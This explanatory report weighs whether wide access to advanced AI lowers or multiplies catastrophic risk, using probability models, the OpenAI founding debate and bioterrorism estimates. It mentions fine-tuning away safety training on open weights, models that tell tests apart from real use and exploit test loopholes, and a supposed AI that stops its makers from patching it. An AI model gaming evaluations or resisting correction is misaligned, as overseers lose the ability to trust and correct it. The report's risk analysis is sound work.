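# Does wide access to advanced AI reduce catastrophic risk or multiply the people who could cause a catastrophe?

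## What does wide access to advanced AI mean, and how did the dispute begin?

In this dispute, advanced AI means general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Access is wide when many people can use the most capable models, and wider when they can also copy and alter them. People who build, study and regulate AI have argued since at least 2015 about whether wide access makes a catastrophe more or less likely. One side holds that when many people have powerful AI, they can deter or stop anyone who uses it to cause harm, and no single company or government can dominate the rest. The other side holds that each new user is another person who might cause a disaster through malice or carelessness.

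The yearly rate of catastrophe is the number of capable actors, multiplied by how often each one makes an attempt and by the fraction of attempts that succeed. Capable actors are people or groups with the means to cause a catastrophe, whether or not they want to. Attempts include reckless acts as well as attacks. If a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, spreading it raises the number of capable actors more or less by definition. People who favour spreading it are betting that attempts will become rarer, or fail more often, by enough to offset the increase.

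### Who holds the weights

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. What matters about access is mostly who has a copy of that file.

Under hosted access, the developer keeps the file containing the model's weights. People use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, and every request runs on computers that the developer controls. Gated access is hosted access limited to vetted users, such as chosen security teams. With open weights, anyone can download the file, run the model on their own machines and modify it.

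| | Can the developer monitor use? | Can the developer refuse? | Can the developer recall or repair the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes, request by request and user by user, though some users get past the refusals | Yes, for everyone at once |
| Gated access | Yes, and the developer knows who is asking | Yes, beginning with who gets in | Yes |
| Open weights | No | Only by training refusals into the model, which users can train out again | No |

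The bottom row is the contentious one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, that anyone with the weights can undo the developer's safety training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Sites that distribute models can take a dangerous one down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Licences don't help much either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. They also point to evidence that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

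(Many people call such models "open source". Usually that overstates it, since the developer has published the weights but kept the training data and much of the code. For the question of risk the weights are what count.)

Open weights also allow uses that hosted access can't. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights let organizations such as hospitals keep sensitive data on their own machines, let people adapt a model to a language that no large company serves, and let outside researchers examine its inner workings.

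Developers can't always keep access at the level they chose. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others, case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within about a week somebody had leaked them. Meta's restriction was much weaker than gated access in the sense above, because every approved researcher received the file itself. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) discuss the leak alongside a second case, in which Google researchers described a technique for cloning an artist's or a person's style in generated images but withheld the code as too easy to abuse. One outsider rebuilt it on a public model in eleven days and released it. Hosted access also depends on keeping the weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could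 withstand the most capable attackers.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Google's Gemini app has passed a billion users a month, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added. Uptake varies widely, from above half the population in some countries to probably below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio and colleagues. Still, hosted access to a good model is close to universal for people with a decent internet connection, so whether to grant it is already settled. The remaining questions are who gets the strongest models, which developers can still restrict or withhold, and whether to publish weights, given that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

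### Four things people call democratisation

Companies that widen access to AI often say they are "democratising" it. Seger and colleagues found that the word is used for four different things: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and control over decisions about it, which they call the democratisation of governance. The argument about catastrophe leads to a different conclusion for each.

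Wider use adds people who might do harm, but if the model is hosted, the developer can monitor them. The benefits don't always depend on wide use, though. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running one, whereas someone looking for new toxins could easily repurpose it. The medicines can reach everyone even if few people have access to the tool.

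Spreading development means letting more people build and alter models. Because this often involves releasing model weights, the worry about multiplying dangerous actors is strongest here. Spreading profits adds no capable actors. One proposed scheme, the Windfall Clause, would bind AI firms to give away a share of their profits once those profits passed a large fraction of world output, such as one percent. It would work just as well if the firms never released any weights.

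Shared governance differs from the others because it can lead to less access. Voters and legislatures already restrict some medicines, and states have restricted nuclear weapons by treaty. A public with a real say over AI might do the same, and Seger and colleagues argue that such a decision would be the democratic one.

People often confuse these meanings. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", and offered this as a reason for publishing his company's models. His complaint was about who decides, but a chief executive who publishes weights for the whole world has also decided alone. People just as often mistake wide use for control over the developer. A billion people using a hosted chatbot place very little constraint on the company that hosts it, since the company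 can cut off their access. Stopping anyone from dominating the rest requires either weights in many hands (or at least many independent developers) or institutions that can give the developers orders. Relying on institutions doesn't increase the number of actors with advanced capabilities, but Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic structures stall easily and have no reach beyond the borders of democracies.

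### Catastrophe, deterrence and risk

A reasonable minimum for a catastrophe is "significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions", the concern of Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. An engineered pandemic would qualify, as would a cyberattack that took down a country's power grid or an AI system that escaped human control and did comparable damage. Scams and fake videos are common and do real harm, but they don't meet this threshold. An AI-assisted seizure of a state should count, because it is the main thing that advocates of wide access fear, and excluding it would settle the dispute in advance.

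Deterrence by punishment threatens attackers with retaliation, so it works only if they can be identified and care what happens to them. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, for example through patched software or stockpiled vaccines, so it also works on people who don't mind dying. How effective denial can be depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to prevent or absorb the attack.

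Two further terms describe what a model adds. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the best alternative. If a novice would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and 5% of the time with the model, the uplift is three percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it, so a model no better than one already free to download adds almost none. Bengio and colleagues note that each release in a long series can look acceptable compared with the one before, even as the total risk rises substantially.

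### The founders' argument

OpenAI was founded on the idea that wide access to AI was probably the safer course. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the founders' early messages about this. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later Altman proposed a laboratory whose AI would serve individual empowerment, which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

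OpenAI announced its launch on December 11, 2015, saying that AI should be an extension of individual human wills (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement the same day, includes the further statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) printed the same words a day later. The version now on OpenAI's own site omits "safely".

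Musk and Altman explained their reasoning more fully to the journalist Steven Levy, who asked whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used their technology. Musk said the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good, that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements", and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Musk told Levy more bluntly that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI" (Greenspun, 2023, *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*).

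The argument for wide access starts roughly from the premise that someone will build very powerful AI whatever anyone else does. On this view, the worst outcome is a single AI far stronger than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or someone malicious got hold of it. Most people don't want a catastrophe, so if everyone has AI of similar strength, the argument goes, those people will hold nearly all of the total power and use it to contain the few who want one.

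Altman's argument that a good majority with AI would contain a bad actor depends on three conditions. First, AI has to improve slowly or evenly enough that nobody's copy gets far ahead of the rest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, made this explicit in March 2016, when he wrote of "many agents with about the same capabilities" keeping a bad actor in check. Second, defence has to keep up with attack, since holding ninety-nine percent of the world's AI doesn't help much if the last one percent can release a plague that nobody can stop. Third, people have to be able to control the AI they run, because an AI that doesn't do what its owner wants isn't an extension of anybody's will. Altman also never said whether the majority would contain a bad actor by punishment or by denial, which have quite different requirements.

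### Alexander's reply

Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander responded on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with *Should AI Be Open?*, which opens with a fable. In 1920, some far-sighted people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and can be made from the engine of a Model T. Its one flaw is that a builder who gets it slightly wrong blows up the hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed, although nobody in the story is malicious.

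Alexander worried more about careless developers than about a malicious Dr. Evil. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI for their own ends, he wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have worked out how to control one. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it's safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and build up a lead. If everything is published, that lead disappears because Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on, so on this view openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace.

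The danger depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI is about as clever as a cow one month and far beyond humans the next. He argued by analogy with evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The stretch of intelligence that matters most may therefore be very short. In a hard takeoff, giving everyone an AI would be pointless, because people would lose control of AIs almost as soon as the first useful one appeared. To show how hard control could be, he used the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally routed drivers off a cliff after years of refinement. Google could patch those errors, but an AI more capable than its makers might prevent them from patching it, and tests on the cow-level version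 might reveal little about how the superhuman version would behave.

Alexander also thought that the founders' approach would bring little benefit. He noted that Microsoft had looked like a permanent monopoly until Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. If an AI could outgrow the US military before the government noticed, he argued, that would already be a hard takeoff, and a reason to keep the research away from malicious people even if the AI stayed obedient. This is probably the weakest part of the essay. It assumes that the government is willing and able to act, and it offers little answer if the government itself seizes power.

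The essay concedes to the founders that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because the main worry is then who owns the AIs. It barely discusses AI that improves step by step but stays hard to control, which looks rather like the world of 2026. Progress has been very fast, but it has come through a succession of models from competing developers, with open-weight versions close behind. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Under these conditions, Dr. Amoral's first download would not necessarily decide the outcome, so defenders would have time to respond, but they would have to use AIs they can't fully trust.

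OpenAI's founders took the reply more seriously than their interviews suggested. On January 2, 2016, Musk forwarded an email that cited Alexander's post, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. Sutskever summarised the argument fairly and concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as powerful AI came nearer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". In Seger and colleagues' terms, this was a retreat from spreading development to spreading benefits. It removes the main support for the answer to Dr. Evil, because people who only receive the benefits of someone else's AI can't contain anyone. On an early mission page, OpenAI told readers to expect formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.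 After GPT-2 in 2019, the company released no open-weight language model until August 2025.

The assumption that defence keeps up with attack got the least attention in 2015. The founders relied on it, while Alexander hardly discussed it because his argument didn't depend on attackers. Seger and colleagues examined it eight years later in their paper on open-sourcing. They accepted that publishing ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, but expected the reverse for highly capable models, for four reasons: users can remove the safeguards, flaws take a lot of research to understand, fixes are rarely simple, and no one can make people who have already downloaded a model install the repaired version. These are decent reasons to think that an open model is hard to keep safe, but they are much less relevant to whether people using that model can protect a hospital's network or spot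 a new virus in time, which is what the founders were counting on.

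## How does the danger grow with the number of people who could cause a catastrophe?

OpenAI's founders were counting on a good majority to contain a few bad actors. The faster the danger rises with the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, the more that majority would have to contain. Simple probability gives a first estimate of how fast it rises.

Suppose that N people or groups can each cause a catastrophe. Each one does so in a given year with probability p, and none of them affects what the others do. The chance that a particular actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe is 1 − p. The chance that all N of them do is that number multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

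yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As long as N × p is well below one, the answer is very nearly N × p, so doubling the number of actors doubles the risk. After that the curve flattens, since a probability can't go above 100%. If p is one in a million, the formula gives these figures:

| Capable actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
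| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | about 690 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | about 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.99% | about 8 months |

Each actor in this table is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the bottom row, each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in a given year, but there are so many actors that at least one catastrophe that year is probable.

The probability p is an actor's chance of trying in a given year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. The top row could describe a thousand actors who each have a one in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year and who succeed one time in ten. If their number grows to 100,000, the yearly risk stays at 0.1% only if each actor becomes a hundred times less likely to try, attempts become a hundred times less likely to succeed, or both fall by a smaller amount, such as ten times each. If each actor is as likely to try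 as before, the success rate has to fall from 10% to 0.1%, which means that defenders who used to stop nine attempts in ten have to stop 999 in a thousand.

For some threats, it may be impossible to offset growth in the number of attackers. But an attack's chance of success often depends more on the target than on the attacker. A vaccine that reliably ends outbreaks works about as well against a million attackers as against a thousand. Whether defences can improve enough, and whether threats of retaliation can make attempts rare enough, are empirical questions.

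The hundredfold requirement also assumes that newcomers are as dangerous as the people they join. The total risk depends on the sum of everyone's separate probabilities of causing a catastrophe. If 99,000 newcomers are each a hundred times less likely to cause one than each of the original thousand, the total risk only about doubles.

### Easy nukes

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) contains the best-known version of this reasoning. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, sees the danger and tries to keep it secret. But to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have to tell them why,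 which would spread the secret further. Eventually any inventive science student can work out how to make the bomb. Governments try to confiscate the glass and batteries, but both are too common, and extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy city after city. Alexander's Model T bomb is a similar thought experiment, except that the builders destroy the world by mistake.

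Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone abhors, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives are as varied as they are now. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, which is a much higher threshold than disruption to key societal functions.

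Bostrom uses the term "the apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If a randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, then a large enough group of capable people will almost certainly include a few who want to.

The number of capable people a society can tolerate depends heavily on how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If the result is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities might well escape destruction. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release, civilization probably ends within a few years, because only one group has to succeed. Ten thousand capable plague-makers are therefore a much greater danger than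 ten thousand capable hackers, even if the two groups are equally ill-intentioned.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, but he leaves open whether it contains one. The paper's remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, involve a degree of surveillance that is itself dangerous. Applied to AI, the hypothesis mostly implies that if a model made mass killing easy, good intentions in nearly everyone wouldn't be enough to prevent it. It gives no reason to think that any particular model does.

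### Sotos's estimate for biotechnology

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, arrived at the same formula while trying to explain why the galaxy seems to contain no other technical civilizations. One possible reason is that they don't last. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses E for the number of entities that control a means of ending civilization and P for the yearly probability that each one triggers it. The chance that a civilization survives y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and its median lifetime is about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

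For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how large E might become for biotechnology, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, and roughly 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. Sotos accepts that far fewer people were actually engineering organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000.

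If 10,000 people could each end civilization, and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year, civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the chance of it ending would reach 1% within the first ten. Sotos also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who write custom genetic programs and package them in viruses to treat patients. If all of them could end civilization, keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would require each person's annual chance of doing so to be below one in a billion, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". These figures assume that the number of capable people stays constant. If it grew by 1% a year, a median lifetime of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

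The algebra is correct, but nobody has measured P. One in ten million is an illustration, and dividing it by a hundred turns 700 years into 70,000. E is also uncertain. Sotos defines it to include only people who can carry out the whole job, from making the weapon to delivering it in sufficient quantity, and better defences lower it. Publishing five papers on genetics does not show that someone can do all this. The 180,000 authors are better understood as a pool from which capable actors might come if the remaining steps became easy.

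### Mistakes by people who mean well

Sotos's P includes ineptitude, gullibility and badly designed safeguards as well as hatred. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how well-meaning people can also multiply the risk.

Suppose that several people can each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the action's value. If the action is harmful, it still happens if just one of them overestimates its value enough to go ahead. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Plenty of other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

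For example, suppose the true value of the action is −1, and each person's error in estimating it follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Any one person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for catastrophes, except that p is now the probability of an honest mistake.

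Small groups rarely act on much worse ideas. If an idea's true value is −3, a single person mistakes it for a good one only about once in 740 cases, and even in a group of four, someone will only rarely go ahead. Among a thousand people, however, there is a 74% chance that at least one sincerely believes the idea is good and acts on it.

Releasing a model's weights fits this pattern well, since one developer can decide to do it alone and no one can reverse it. The numbers probably overstate the risk here, though, because they are calculated as if developers' errors were independent. Developers run similar tests and read each other's results, so ten of them may amount to only three or four independent chances of a mistake.

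Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position hold back more than their own judgment would suggest. In one version of the model, four people should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 1, whereas one person alone could act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly vindicate this principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same point in reply. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it offers little reassurance when a single error could wipe out humanity, because no historical record could contain such a case.

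Skilled and well-funded people also make mistakes about what their own technology will do. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, or eight at most. It yielded fifteen. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the reaction. Bostrom notes that Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that it was lucky the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead. In biology, Sotos points to a pandemic, under way by early 1978, that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory and whose descendants circulated for thirty years.

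Accidents also widen the group of people who contribute to the risk. Very few people want to commit mass murder, so nearly all capable actors add almost nothing to the risk of a deliberate attack. But many of them will want to do ambitious work with dangerous tools, which is enough to make an accident possible. Each of them may be careful, and the chance of disaster per project may be tiny, but there are far more projects than attacks.

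### More competitors, less caution

So far p has stayed the same as N grows, but competition between developers could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The teams' enmity towards one another, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

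In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, the risk of disaster among n teams is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to one, two teams produce a 50% risk and five produce an 80% risk. Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins, but that matters less to a team with many rivals, which will probably lose anyway.

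If every team knows all the capabilities, extra teams increase the risk. If each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce it. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%, but at a µ of 6 the same change lowers it from about 2% to 0.5%. The risk falls in the second case because only teams that know they are weak cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many opponents when capabilities differ widely.

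Published weights would tend to narrow those differences, because everyone could start from the same model. As µ approaches zero, teams in all three versions abandon safety altogether. This is roughly what Alexander fears from the careless Dr. Amoral.

How much weight this model deserves is debatable. It contains one race with one winner, so no team ever learns from a rival's accident, and no regulator intervenes. Real developers release one AI system after another and have many chances to notice trouble. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that teams that lose the race can't cause a disaster, since real developers who come second still have a powerful AI. The model does establish that the number of developers affects how much care each one takes, and that more competitors usually means less care.

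### Actors are not independent

The formula also treats attackers as unaware of each other. A first attack would publicize the method, and Bostrom expects the idea to become far more prominent afterward. A failed attack might make further attacks less likely by prompting governments to tighten controls, but Sotos's model leaves out this possibility because it does not include near misses.

A less obvious kind of dependence comes from not knowing p. With a million actors and a p of one in a million, the yearly risk is 63%, as in the table. But there might instead be a 90% chance that the attack is practically impossible for all of them, perhaps because some step in the biology is harder than it looks, and a 10% chance that it's feasible and p is one in 100,000. The average p is still one in a million, but the yearly risk is about 10%. The cumulative risk barely rises in later years, because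 more time makes no difference if the attack is impossible.

Sotos argues that variation in P around its average can only shorten a civilization's life. That is true of differences between individuals when their actual average is fixed, but uncertainty that applies to everyone at once has the opposite effect. The frightening figures in the table therefore apply if we know that a million people have the capability. If we merely suspect it, we should expect either no catastrophe or, quite possibly, several. This is only limited reassurance, because a decision to release a model has to account for the bad case too, and the weights may have been public for years by the time anyone knows which case is real.

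The need for accomplices is a stronger reason to doubt the simple calculation. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept that among eight billion people a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they argue that this would be much harder for one person than for a group, and a group generally needs members who share that goal. Few ideologies can unite people around killing everyone. They identify three plausible ones: the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, the extreme environmentalist belief that humanity should be sacrificed for other species, and the moral view that all human life should end in order to end suffering. No violent group has yet explicitly adopted the third.

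### How many people want mass death?

Some groups have tried to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader believed that he had to bring on the apocalypse, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. They conclude that the ambition of such groups has "vastly outweighed their capability", and that the likelihood of terrorists destroying humanity is extremely low in the near to medium term. These failures show that at least a few groups have had real intent, and that practical obstacles, rather than deterrence, have held them back so far.

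Rates of ordinary terrorism put a rough ceiling on the rate of attacks meant to wipe out humanity. *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a database of attacks from 2010 to 2019 and finds about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide. The rate is about one for every three million in the European Union, Britain, the United States and a few similar countries. Most of these attacks killed nobody, and groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA have political aims that they couldn't achieve if everyone died, so attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer than attacks in general.

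The one in a million used for p above is therefore close to the worldwide rate of terrorist attacks of every kind. It is almost certainly much too high as the rate at which an ordinary person with the means would cause a catastrophe. But the rate of attacks varies widely between groups. In the same analysis, it is around 60 a year per million self-described Northern Irish nationalists and below 0.1 per million environmentalists in Britain and America. The definitions are rough, and these are counts of attacks rather than attackers. Still, differences that large suggest that the danger depends on who acquires a capability and on the politics where they live, as well as on how many people have it.

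Counting only people who want human extinction underestimates the number who might cause a catastrophe. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a chapter on people who would willingly destroy the world, distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone with the first aim would count as a threat in this report, as would a group that wanted to disable a country's power grid for purely political reasons.

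### What AI changes

The greatest danger comes from people with both the intent and the means to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 worldwide, would start a deadly epidemic if they could, and that 80,000 people have the necessary skill. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008, so there is less than a 1% chance that even one exists. If AI gave the skill to 80 million people and no one's intentions changed, the expected number would be eight.

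These numbers are invented, and access to a model doesn't by itself make anyone capable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A model that answers questions can supply much of the first two, but it's less clear how it would provide a laboratory or funds. Zhang says that people who assess models before release often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes it hard to turn a test result into a number of capable actors. Local conditions matter too. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Qi Haotian argues that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily.

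The greatest change might come from AI agents that do the work of accomplices. If a lone misanthrope no longer has to recruit a chemist or programmer who shares their aim, the filter that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe stops working. They list AI among the advances that could considerably lower the barriers.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most careful attempt to quantify the danger, but it covers only the narrow threat of individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, estimates that about 89,000 people could already engineer such a virus. That number would rise to about 981,000 if a hypothetical AI enabled an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise influenza and helped them plan an attack, and nobody took further precautions.

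| | Before | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic | 0.15% | about 1% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are less likely to try to make a virus than laboratory biologists with doctorates. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million of these biologists would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with science or engineering degrees and 0.01 in a million others. The AI doubles the last two rates, but they remain well below the biologists' rate. The biologists might instead be less likely to try than the newcomers, since they have careers to lose and colleagues who would notice something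 odd. In that case, the risk would grow faster than the number of capable people.

Dividing Righetti's original 0.15% by 89,000 gives a p of less than two in a hundred million, about sixty times lower than the figure in the first table. At that rate, it would take around forty million capable people to bring the yearly chance of an epidemic to 50%. But such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people by Righetti's central estimate, so even a 1% yearly chance is a lot to accept.

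Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed these estimates and gave their own. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.1% a year before and 0.6% after. All eleven were very uncertain, and their agreement may reflect shared guesswork, because attacks of this sort have almost no precedent.

Righetti assumes that about 20% of attacks would take off into an epidemic. If Righetti's central figures are right, including how often people would attempt attacks, better defences would have to cut that share to about 3% to bring the yearly risk back to 0.15% with 981,000 capable people.

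## Can people and states armed with AI deter one another?

Threats of punishment, like better defences, could offset Righetti's hypothetical AI. On the same central figures, they would do so if they cut the number of attempts to about a seventh.

People who think wide access to AI could deter attacks need to assume only that most users are prudent, not that they are kind. A country or group that alone has a decisive weapon can use it without fear, but if many have one, an attacker has to worry about retaliation from the victim, the victim's allies, and bystanders who fear being next. Each new capable actor is therefore another potential retaliator, and nobody has to trust one government or company to keep the peace. Nuclear history seems to fit this argument. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki when no other country had atomic weapons, and nobody has used one in war since a second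 country acquired them.

### What a threat of punishment needs

Suppose that an attack would bring the attacker a gain G, and that punishment would cost them L. Let a be the chance that someone identifies the attacker, and r the chance that someone then retaliates. A prudent attacker holds back if

a × r × L > G

If an attacker would lose ten times as much from punishment as they would gain from the attack, then a × r, the chance that they are identified and punished, only has to exceed 10%. A 40% chance of identification and a 30% chance of retaliation once identified would give 12%, so deterrence can work even when detection is poor and resolve is doubtful.

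But the terms multiply, so deterrence fails if any of them is close to zero. Someone has to be able to identify the attacker, and someone has to survive who can retaliate. The attacker has to have something to lose and has to believe the threat, because deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates of a and r. The extent to which these conditions hold varies greatly with the kind of attacker.

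| | Can anyone identify the attacker? | Does the attacker have something to lose? | Will the attacker believe the threat? | Can anyone still retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Nearly always after an invasion, less surely after a cyberattack or an outbreak | Yes: cities, territory and its rulers' power | Usually, if the attack threatens the victim's survival | Yes, if some of the victim's forces survive |
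| Criminal group | Sometimes, often late | Yes: money and freedom | Often not, if a friendly government shelters it | Yes, since criminals want a world to spend money in |
| Apocalyptic sect | Often, because it needs recruits and premises | Some members do, but a leader who wants the world to end may not | Perhaps, but may not care | Not if the attack goes as planned |
| Lone individual | Hard beforehand, easier afterwards | Most people do, but a suicidal attacker doesn't | Depends on the person | Depends on the weapon |

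States come out well, and criminals fairly well where the police can reach them. The sect is the worst case. For someone like Aum Shinrikyo's leader, L is roughly zero, so improving a and r makes no difference. (Followers with families and doubts may still respond to threats, or inform on the leader.)

Fear of prison already restrains most individuals who might otherwise do something terrible. The state does the punishing, and it can already take away nearly everything a person has, so giving victims powerful AI would hardly raise L, the loss an attacker faces if punished. It might raise a, the chance of identifying the attacker, by helping investigators, but investigators could have AI without everyone else having it too. The success of criminal law is therefore evidence that punishment deters individuals, but it doesn't support arming the public with AI.

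Threats also do little to prevent accidents. They can persuade a developer or laboratory to take more care, but someone who believes a project is safe does not expect to be punished for it.

### More nuclear states, more safety?

The idea that more armed actors can mean more safety comes largely from the study of nuclear weapons. The classic statement of it is *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) by Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that states behave much alike because each has to look after its own security.

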